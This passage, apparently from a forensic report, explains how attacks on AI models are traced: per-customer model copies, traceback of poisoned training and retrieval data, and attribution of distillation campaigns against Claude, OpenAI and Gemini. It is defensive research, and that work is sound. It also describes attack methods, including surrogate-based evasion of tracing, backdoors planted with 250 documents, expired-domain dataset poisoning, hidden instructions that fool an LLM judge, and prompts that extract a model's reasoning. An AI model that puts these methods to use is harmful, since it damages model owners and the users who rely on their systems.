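*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (Zhang, Tann and Chang, 2021) proposed giving customers different copies of a model so that an attack developed on one would be less likely to work on another. Later researchers used the differences to trace attacks. *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who uses the model in their own self-driving car to design a defaced road sign that will fool other cars. An investigator who finds the sign wants to know whose copy the attacker used.

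Each copy combines a shared classifier with a small "tracer" network that differs between customers:

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x).

Here x is the image, Mᵢ is customer i's copy, C is the shared classifier and Tᵢ is the tracer. C and Tᵢ each score every possible label, and α sets how much the tracer contributes. The tracer is deliberately easy to fool, so an attack on the whole model tends to exploit the tracer's weaknesses. All the tracers come from one original, but each assigns its outputs to the labels in a different order. A change to the image that pushes one customer's tracer towards "dog" may push another's towards "truck".

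To trace an image, the investigator runs it through every tracer. Suppose the image shows a cat and the attack made the model label it "dog". Customer 1's tracer gives "dog" a score of 0.6 and "cat" −0.5, a difference of 1.1. Customer 2's gives "dog" 0.1 and "cat" 0.2, a difference of −0.1. The investigator picks the copy whose tracer gives the largest difference, in this case customer 1's.

The method identified the correct copy out of five in 90–98% of cases at the highest setting of α used for tracing, compared with 20% for guessing. This setting reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. At the lowest setting, tracing accuracy was 70–97%. Fang and colleagues estimated from scores in one of the easier tests that tracing accuracy would still be above 96% with ten copies.

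These averages include attacks that worked only on the attacker's own copy, which are easy to trace and would not have harmed another customer. The table gives results for two attack methods, HSJA and QEBA, with 1,000 adversarial examples at each setting.

| Attack | α | Examples that also fooled another copy | Of those, traced correctly | All examples traced correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 0.05 | 686 | 93.0% | 95.2% |
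| HSJA | 0.10 | 254 | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| HSJA | 0.15 | 108 | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| QEBA | 0.05 | 308 | 81.8% | 94.4% |
| QEBA | 0.10 | 318 | 90.9% | 97.1% |
| QEBA | 0.15 | 342 | 94.2% | 98.0% |

For HSJA, increasing α stopped most attacks from transferring to other copies, but made those that still transferred harder to trace. For an investigator tracing an attack that succeeded against another customer, the relevant accuracy in these tests is therefore 75–94%, even though the overall figures are all above 94%.

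Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, mark each customer's copy of a model with a random mask. Their published code divides the model into a "head", which processes the image first, and a "tail" that all customers share. Each customer has a separately trained head, and the mask acts on the image before the head receives it. Changing pixels that the mask blocks has no effect on that copy's answer, so an effective attack has to change some of the others. An investigator can compare the pattern of changes with each customer's mask.

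Tracing the attacker is easier with the original image, but Cheng and colleagues also developed a version that does not need it. Their demonstration code uses 50 copies of the model and tries to trace each attacker from one adversarial example. It keeps only examples that fool at least one other copy as well as the attacker's own, which makes the test closer to a real attack on another customer.

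### How many copies, and how many attackers

Fang and colleagues' basic method can make only K × (K − 1) copies of a model with K labels. A model with ten labels allows 90 copies, but a classifier that sorts email into "phishing" and "legitimate" allows only two. In the supplement to *Tracing the Origin* (2023), they create more variants by cutting the image into blocks and rearranging them before the tracer receives it. With five copies, this identified the source of 98.8% of HSJA examples and 99.8% of QEBA examples in one set of images. The mail-security firm would need an equivalent for text and have to test it on far more than five customers.

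An attacker with several copies can make tracing harder. Zhang, Tann and Chang point out that one person could buy copies under several names, so false accounts are a problem here as well as in query logs. Combining copies may also help the attack succeed, because the attacker can look for weaknesses that all the copies share. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) describes this as a way to reduce the protection that different copies provide.

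When Fang and colleagues created adversarial examples that fooled two copies at once, tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. They restored it to 97.5% by also varying the main classifier in each copy. But this experiment covered only one attack, one type of network and collusion using two copies.

Anti-collusion codes from digital watermarking are another possible defence. Suppose four copies carry the marks 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and a combined attack preserves a 1 only where both copies have one. An attack made with the first two copies would leave 0011, which no other pair would produce, so the investigator could identify both copies. Adversarial examples may not combine marks so neatly, and a code cannot show whether one person bought both copies.

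### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

An attacker can avoid both kinds of tracing by testing the input repeatedly on a surrogate model, which runs on the attacker's own computer and is not one of the copies the company marked. If the attacker then sends the finished input only once, the company can't find a series of similar queries or recover a customer's mark.

Fang and colleagues' tracing rule could lead investigators to falsely accuse a customer, because it always selects the copy with the largest difference, even when the attacker used none of the copies. As in toolchain recovery, investigators would need an "unknown" category, here for images that score below a set minimum, and would have to test it on attacks made with outside surrogates. In the team's experiments, the source copy usually scored well above the others, which suggests that a threshold might work.

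Surrogates also have drawbacks for the attacker. Lee and colleagues note that the attacker needs training data similar to the victim's, and that copying a complex model can require a lot of computing power. An attacker who trains the surrogate on the victim's answers also has to collect them. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's spam model got their scores from email headers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that some methods create each training query by slightly altering an earlier one. Similarity detection might flag such queries, but a varied collection of ordinary emails would be much less conspicuous.

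If the surrogate is a poor match, the attacker may have to finish the attack by querying the real model. Li, Shan and colleagues tested two attacks that used surrogates to reduce queries. The attacks still needed more than 1,200 queries on average, and Blacklight detected them after two. The attacker avoids leaving this evidence only if the surrogate is good enough to make those queries unnecessary.

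### What the mail-security firm could still find

If a phishing email gets through, the mail-security firm can search its stored submissions for earlier drafts. A near-identical draft submitted before the first known delivery would be especially useful, because an innocent customer would probably not have had the message yet. The firm could then check who paid for the account that submitted it, where the user logged in from, and whether the draft contained the same link as the finished email.

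The attacker may have tested the drafts without using the scoring interface. Anyone with a mailbox at a customer company could email drafts to that mailbox and read the scores in the headers. The interface logs would not show these tests, but the firm's mail records would show one mailbox receiving dozens of similar messages and the servers that sent them.

Finding no drafts in the query logs would not prove that the attacker had built a surrogate. The logs may be incomplete, or the attacker may have used a simple trick without testing it, which would fit Apruzzese and colleagues' findings about real attackers.

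An attacker who prepared everything offline still has to deliver the email and give the victim a way to respond, such as a link, phone number or reply address. The firm can investigate these as it would in any phishing case.

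## Tracing poisoned data to the person who supplied it

An attacker who poisons a model's training data may never contact the company that runs the model. When the model misbehaves, perhaps months later, investigators have to work backwards. They look for the data items that caused the bad behaviour, then the web page or contributor that supplied those items, the account that controlled the page, the person who used the account, and anyone who paid or ordered that person to act. Researchers have concentrated on the first step, which they call traceback, and in laboratory tests the best methods find nearly all the responsible items. The later steps depend on records that somebody may have deleted or never made.

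### Scoring each training example

One way to trace bad behaviour is to ask how the model would differ if its developers had left out a particular training example. Retraining the model once for every example would answer this, but large models learn from far too many examples. An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

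I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output under investigation, θ* is the trained model's parameters and L is the loss. Each ∇L is a gradient like the one in FGSM, but with an entry for each parameter instead of each pixel. The Hessian, H, describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse accounts for some parameters shifting more easily than others. A high positive score means the model would probably be less likely to produce z′ if it had never learned from z.

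The simplest version leaves out H and takes the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient for a bad output is (2, −1). A document with the gradient (1.8, −0.9) scores 2 × 1.8 + (−1) × (−0.9) = 4.5. An ordinary document with the gradient (0.1, 0.4) scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Training on the first document pushed the model towards the bad output, and training on the ordinary one pushed it slightly away.

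The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. It also scores examples one at a time, but poisoning usually needs a group. If 250 documents together create a backdoor, removing any one of them may change almost nothing.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the scores work on small language models. They trained a second model without any of the examples that had a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, to confirm that the first model had learned the property from those examples. They then checked what share of the ten highest-scoring examples had the property. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% did. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, at most 35% did. Many of the other high-scoring sentences mentioned only the city or only the country. These sentences may have helped the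 model learn the fact, but the researchers warn of "unwarranted blame", and an investigator who treated every high score as a sign of poisoning would accuse many innocent writers.

Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They left out the Hessian and used only the last four blocks of the model's layers. They tested the method on two models that had learned to write insecure code and then begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by comparing their gradients with those of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where guessing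 would give 50%.

Scores can be good enough for cleaning a dataset. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of the examples in a large public collection, and models trained on the rest were harder to manipulate. But that 20% is nearly 190,000 examples, most of which look harmless, so a high score is no basis for accusing the person who wrote the example.

Scores based on other signals can be much more precise. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes RepT, a method that uses the model's internal representations of each example. In one test, the researchers put a backdoor into 250 of the 5,000 examples used to fine-tune (further train) an existing model. RepT found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while ordinary gradient methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. To use RepT, the investigator must already have a prompt that triggers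 the backdoor.

### Discarding innocent data until the poison remains

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, search for a group of responsible examples instead of scoring them individually. Their method starts with the whole training set and repeatedly discards innocent data:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient for making the model "unlearn" it, so that the model gives every label the same probability. Examples with similar gradients affected the model in similar ways.
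2. Sort the examples into two clusters according to these gradients.
3. Adjust a copy of the model so that it forgets one cluster but still performs well on the rest of the data.
4. Give this copy the input that fooled the original model. If the copy makes the same mistake at least as confidently, discard the forgotten cluster as innocent.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no cluster can be split off and discarded.

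The test in the fourth step is

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ),

where xₐ is the attack input, yₐ is the wrong label, F is the original model and F⁻ is the copy that has forgotten a cluster. The loss ℓ is low when a model confidently gives the wrong label. Suppose a sticker makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit, with a loss of 0.05. If the loss is 0.04 after the model forgets cluster A and 2.3 after it forgets cluster B, then A is innocent and B contains the poison.

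The table gives some of the results. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

| Attack | Training examples | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square as trigger, small photographs | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| Yellow square as trigger, ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 minutes |
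| Glasses as trigger, face recognition | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 minutes |
| Poisoned images with correct labels, small photographs | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

An influence function scored below 69% on both precision and recall in the first of these tests. On ImageNet, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues also tried four ways an attacker might thwart their own method, and the most effective reduced its precision and recall by less than 4%.

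Attribution needs high precision because a false positive could lead to a false accusation, and high recall because several people may have supplied the poison. In the face-recognition test, the poisoned photographs that the method missed had contributed very little to the attack. Removing them lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random. Missing them therefore hardly matters for repairing the model, but an accomplice who had supplied only weak examples might escape notice.

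The method needs the model, the complete training set, and the exact input and wrong label from the attack. A company that can provide all of these must still show that poisoning caused the mistake, since an evasion attack or an ordinary error can produce the same wrong label. The backdoor tests on images also favored the method because the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data.

### Finding 250 documents

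A backdoor in a large language model may require far less poisoned data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, but 100 were not. Each contained ordinary text, a trigger and a passage of gibberish, and the models learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the researchers taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data.

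When an attack needs only 250 documents, it is hard to narrow down the suspects. One person could write that many without money or accomplices, so the scale of the operation is not evidence of a state or a large gang. The attacker could also post one document on each of 250 websites, so that no contributor stands out for supplying an unusual amount.

When poisoned documents are rare, even a very low error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, which traces malicious suggestions from a code-completion model to the training examples that caused them. It missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples, and in one test it wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean ones, a rate of 0.05%. If the same rate applied to a collection of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would wrongly flag about 50,000 clean documents,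 and only about one flagged document in 200 would be poisoned.

The search is much easier if the investigator knows the trigger and has the training data. Every poisoned document in the gibberish experiment contained the trigger, so an ordinary text search would find all 250, and one person could read them in a few days. But users who report strange output may not know which part of their prompt caused it.

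The behaviour can also fade before anyone investigates. Souly and colleagues gave some models a backdoor that made them switch from English to German, and it slowly weakened as the models were trained further on clean data. An investigator who has only the latest version of a model may be unable to reproduce the behaviour users reported.

### When a system looks up documents before answering

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and give the most relevant ones to a language model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker can poison the collection without changing the model. Suppose a system answers the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" with "Tim Cook" because somebody has inserted false documents. The documents remain separate files, so an investigator can remove one and ask the question again, which takes far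 less computation than retraining a model.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first traceback system for these attacks. It starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the five documents most similar to the question and asks a language model whether each one is designed to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the flagged documents, retrieves replacements, and repeats the check until it has five documents that the model has not flagged. In tests with three attacks on three collections, it classified 97.4–99.6% of the documents correctly.

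Largely the same team soon tested RAGForensics against four other attacks in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). In these attacks, the poisoned documents made the system refuse to answer. On two collections, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned documents, because instructions hidden in them misled the language model judging them.

The team's newer system, RAGOrigin, does not ask a model whether each document is poisoned. It ranks the documents by their similarity to the question and tests them in batches of five to see which batches reproduce the wrong answer. It stops when half of the batches it has tested do not, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates. Each candidate u then receives a responsibility score:

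RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3.

ES measures how similar the document is to the question, according to the system's search tool. SC measures how well a language model can predict the question given the document, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale, where 0 is the average for the candidates, and averages them to get a score for each document. A document with values of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 would score 1.2, and one with values of 0.8, −0.6 and −1.1 would score −0.3. RAGOrigin then divides the candidates into two groups by score and labels the higher group as poisoned.

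On the same two collections, RAGOrigin classified at least 97% of the candidates correctly under all nine attacks. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean documents and missed almost none of the poisoned ones. A search took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Both systems need full access to the document collection and someone who notices a wrong answer and reports it honestly. They do not need access to the language model's internals, so they suit companies that rent a model. RAGForensics cannot trace attacks designed to produce random wrong answers, because those answers are too loosely connected to the documents that caused them.

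A document can also be responsible for a wrong answer without being malicious. An old news article that names a former chief executive could receive a high score because it closely matches a question about who runs the company and leads the model to an outdated answer. RAGOrigin always splits documents into two groups, so it will label some as poisoned even if there was no attack. RAGForensics offers a partial check, in which operators remove the flagged documents and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the fault probably lies with the language model. This check would not clear the old article, because removing it would correct the answer.

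Newer tracing systems require investigators to know less and locate the poison more precisely. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which needs no reported wrong answer and was faster than RAGForensics in the researchers' tests. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes RAGCharacter, which records how the RAG system produces each answer. If someone later reports a problem, RAGCharacter uses that record to look for the responsible passage within the documents.

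Locating the poisoned passage could change who the suspect is. If the poison is in a reader's comment below an honest article, the investigator needs the commenter's account, and the site's owner is only a witness. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for such systems, sorts traceback methods by whether they work on passages, documents or whole datasets. None of these methods identifies the author. If several attackers poisoned the same collection, a list of the responsible documents does not show which ones came from the same person.

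### From a document to an account

The evidence linking poisoned data to its supplier is strongest when contributors must identify themselves before supplying anything. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a central server, which can record who sent each change. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that traces a poisoned model to the participants responsible. Investigators can thus trace the bad behaviour directly to a contributor, although somebody may have hacked that contributor's device.

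Data from the public web is much harder to trace. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit the way developers share large image datasets. Many of these datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images.

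An attacker would not need that many. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains, without serving any poison, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets that they could have poisoned.

An investigator who traced a poisoned image to its web address might suspect the wrong person, because the domain may have belonged to someone else, such as a photography club, when the developers compiled the dataset's list of addresses. Registration records may show that the domain later changed hands, but the new owner may have hidden their identity with a privacy service and a stolen payment card.

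The investigator might not find the poisoned image at that address. Of the traffic to the researchers' domains, 77% carried the default user-agent label of a single download program, so an attacker could serve poisoned images to that program and ordinary ones to anyone using a web browser.

Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks of this kind by looking for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed. They had the original images for a dataset called CC3M, and among its domains with more than ten images, they found only one that had a new owner and whose images looked different. It belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original images, only numerical summaries. Within about five months of its release, 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one image that no longer closely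 matched its summary. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious. Websites change all the time, so changed content is very weak evidence of poisoning.

Wikipedia keeps better records, because its public edit history shows which account made each edit and when, even after volunteers reverse it. They usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but many training datasets use copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy a particular article and make a false edit just before, so that the copy kept the false text after volunteers corrected the live article. An account that repeatedly made edits just before articles were copied would be more suspicious than an ordinary vandal's. But the attacker may have created the account only for this purpose,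 so identifying it might not lead to a person.

Copying can prevent an investigator from tracing poisoned text to its source, even when every website keeps good records. If a forum post contains poisoned text and ten other sites repost it, traceback may flag all eleven copies. The investigator then has to find the earliest one, but its author may have deleted it, and the date printed on a page may be false. People can also pass on poisoned text without knowing it. An employee might paste a useful-looking paragraph into a company's internal guide, or a data broker might sell a collection that includes the attacker's pages. Shan and colleagues note that training data often passes through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers. The investigator may need records from each of them, and would still have to establish whether any of them intended harm.

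Delay makes tracing harder. The developers of COYO-700M, another image dataset, took nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains had already expired by the day of its release. A company might train a model on it months later, and an attacker with a backdoor can wait for a good moment to use it. By then, the hosting company may have deleted the login records for the account that uploaded the poison.

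### Whether a trigger can link incidents

The attacker chooses the trigger, so a recovered trigger might link incidents as a distinctive piece of malware does. How strong that link is depends on how likely another attacker is to use the same trigger. In the RepT test, the trigger was the letters "TY", and the researchers had followed the settings of a public project on backdoors. Anyone else who followed those settings could end up with the same trigger, so finding "TY" in two models would be little evidence of who had poisoned them.

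Two attackers would almost never choose the same random string of twelve letters by chance, so if one such string triggered backdoors in two companies' models, the backdoors would almost certainly have a common origin. That origin might be a single act of poisoning, if both companies trained on the same poisoned web pages or adapted the same poisoned model. The two companies' investigators could then combine their evidence about it.

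The investigator needs the exact trigger to make this comparison. If an attacker has used it in an email or a prompt, the victim may have a copy. Otherwise the investigator has to reconstruct it from the model. Neural Cleanse, a defensive tool, tries to reconstruct small triggers. Shan and colleagues adapted it and three other defences for traceback, and all four failed against stronger attacks.

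An investigator who suspects a particular trigger could test it on other models. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the exact trigger generally activated the backdoor, while similar-looking ones did not. If a second company's model reacted to the exact string but not to close variants, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned the same backdoor.

A trigger is much weaker evidence once other attackers can copy it, as with the leaked implant in the earlier example. Companies that want to use a trigger to link incidents therefore have a reason to share it privately instead of publishing it.

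Some companies already use triggers as identifying marks. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which a model's owner plants a secret trigger that makes the model give a particular response. If someone steals the model, the owner can demonstrate the response as evidence of ownership. This works because the owner wants to be identified and can show that they knew the secret. An attacker doesn't want to be identified, but if police found the trigger on a suspect's computer, in a file that reliably predated the attack, it would be good evidence that the suspect had known about the backdoor in advance, though not that they had planted it.

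### How the chain weakens for the mail-security firm

Suppose that in November someone buys an expired domain that used to offer sample emails for staff training. The buyer keeps the old samples and adds 60 harmless invoices, all with the same odd reference number. A mail-security firm copies the site in December and trains its classifier on the new samples. The following September, a phishing email with that number gets past the classifier, and a recipient reports it.

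The firm's investigators try to follow the trail back to the buyer. They estimate the chance of getting each link right, assuming that they have got the previous ones right:

- They identify the samples that caused the mistake: 0.9.
- They identify the website that supplied those samples: 0.8. Other sites have copied some of them.
- They identify the account that controlled the website when the samples appeared: 0.5. A privacy service conceals the domain's owner.
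- They identify the person who used the account: 0.4. The payment card may be stolen.

The chance of getting all four right is the product of these figures:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.144, or about 14%.

After the first two links the figure is still 72%, so the investigators can be fairly confident about which website to stop using. It falls to 36% for identifying the account and 14% for identifying the person. Finding out whether anyone had hired that person would add another uncertain link.

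Better records would help, and the table shows how much each kind might improve the result. The new probabilities are invented too.

| Link | Without the record | Record to keep | With the record | Whole chain if only this link improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake to samples | 0.9 | Each week's training data and model, and the email that got through | 0.99 | 16% |
| Samples to website | 0.8 | The web address, collection time, hash and a full copy of each sample | 0.95 | 17% |
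| Website to account | 0.5 | The domain's registration and hosting details at the time of collection | 0.7 | 20% |
| Account to person | 0.4 | Payment and login records at the domain seller and hosting company | 0.7 | 25% |

With all four kinds of record, the chance of identifying the right person would be 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 46%. Improving traceback alone, the focus of most research, would add less than two percentage points to the original 14%. Improving the later links would help most, but the firm has the least control over them. It can save its own training data and note who hosted a website, while only the domain seller and the hosting company have the payment and login records. The firm should ask them to preserve these records as soon as it suspects poisoning, even before finishing the traceback.

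Hashes help establish when the samples changed. Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset publishers include a hash of each item, so that anyone who downloads it later can detect a substitution. If the mail-security firm stored a hash every time it visited the website, it could narrow the substitution down to the period between two visits and ask the hosting company for the logs from that period instead of the whole year. Even a harmless edit changes a hash, so the firm would also need the saved copies to see what was different.

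The firm would have a much better chance if the attacker had used its report buttons to poison the classifier, because its records would show which customer account had sent each false report. If the second and third probabilities rose to 0.95 and the others stayed the same, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4, or about 32%. The main uncertainty would then be whether the account's owner had sent the reports or somebody had stolen the password.

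The investigators can also look for the sender through the phishing email's links, servers and reply address. The email quoted the reference number, so the sender probably knew about the backdoor. If someone had used the same payment card to buy both the expired domain and the server that sent the email, the firm could directly link the planting to the attack, even without knowing the cardholder's real name.

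## Linking accounts and traffic to the laboratories that copy hosted models

Someone who copies a hosted model has to query it repeatedly, whereas someone who poisons a model may never contact its owner. A hosted model runs on its owner's computers, so every question and answer passes through the owner's systems. In 2026 Anthropic used records of this traffic to accuse named Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models. Its disclosures are the best-documented attributions of attacks on AI models so far.

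### Why copying a model leaves so many records

AI companies routinely distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper "student" to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Illicit distillation applies the same method to another company's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes what the laboratories wanted from Claude, which could provide answers to train on directly, write tens of thousands of tasks for their own model to practise on, or grade that model's attempts. Several laboratories also used specially designed requests to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, because a student model can learn more from the reasoning than from the final answer alone.

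Copying a hosted model takes a lot of requests, and a single account that sent millions would quickly attract attention, so a laboratory needs many accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese laboratory must also hide its location. Each account has an email address, a payment method and a login history, and each request has a time, a network address and the text sent. When Anthropic bans some of the accounts, the laboratory has to open others, which creates more records.

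A single request may look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. When hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, the pattern suggests that somebody is distilling the model, but investigators need other evidence to identify who is responsible.

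### Anthropic's three disclosures

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer. In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, as Freifeld reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September Anthropic described activity by seven laboratories: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

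The figures cover different periods. The daily averages in the table assume that "May to July" means the whole of all three months.

| Disclosure | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | Unknown |
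| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

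In September Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime or for MiniMax's more recent activity.

The two Alibaba figures both include traffic from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an online companion to a think tank's report, combines only the February and June disclosures, for a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. Those two disclosures cover different exchanges, but the total leaves out everything Anthropic added in September.

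The unequal periods also distort comparisons between laboratories. Moonshot's total in the September report is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's total covers only two weeks. Per day, Anthropic counted more than three times as many exchanges from DeepSeek as from Moonshot.

The number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba rose steeply between June and September. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, roughly 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the average in the June letter. The published figures do not show whether Alibaba greatly expanded its campaign after the letter, which would fit the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day that Anthropic reported, or whether Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

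### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter of 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on competition with China. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote its claim that "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party services that hid the source of requests. According to Taipei Times (2026), an internal review suggested this. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically.

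Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that OpenAI's letter corroborates the pattern in Anthropic's February disclosure. The corroboration is strongest for DeepSeek, which both companies accused within two weeks of each other. OpenAI later also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model show its full reasoning. Google inferred from the wide range of questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It did not name a culprit, but said that extraction attempts in general came from companies and researchers around the world.

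Google's tracker does not identify who was behind the Gemini campaign, but some later accounts say that Google accused Chinese companies. Mahmood (2026), in written testimony to the House committee, cited the tracker and listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all blamed Chinese companies in February. Uren's earlier *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported only that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries. An analyst who relied on the later accounts would count Google as a third accuser of Chinese laboratories.

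### Infrastructure, behaviour and targets

In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign using network addresses, infrastructure indicators and request metadata (information attached to a request other than its text). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Most of this evidence resembles what analysts use after an ordinary intrusion.

Shared infrastructure helps group accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and reached them through residential proxies, which make requests appear to come from home internet connections. Moonshot relayed requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If hundreds of accounts share a few payment cards, one party probably paid for them. But that party may be a reseller,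 and an address in Japan is little help in identifying a customer in Beijing.

Coordinated behaviour is good evidence that one system controls a group of accounts, but that system may belong to a reseller that serves many unrelated people. Anthropic saw traffic with identical patterns and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts. It interpreted this as load balancing, which means spreading requests so that no account becomes overloaded or conspicuous. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Resellers also balance their customers' requests across a pool, so these patterns don't rule out a reseller.

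An attacker's targets can point to a particular laboratory if they match its products. Anthropic found that the timing of the MiniMax campaign matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. Anthropic had also detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A match with a later release is more convincing if investigators had already identified the suspect, because they could not have chosen the laboratory whose release date fit best.

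When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This shows that MiniMax was following Anthropic's releases closely, but almost anybody copying Claude would want the newest version, so the switch is weak evidence that MiniMax was responsible.

Timing was also part of the case against Xiaomi, which replayed its own users' conversations to Claude and saved the results for training. Most of the requests began just as an extended free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. Anthropic suggested that Xiaomi might have offered the trial to collect conversations for distillation. But companies often use free trials to attract customers, so the trial is weak evidence that Xiaomi had planned this when it offered the trial.

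### The attacker's own instructions

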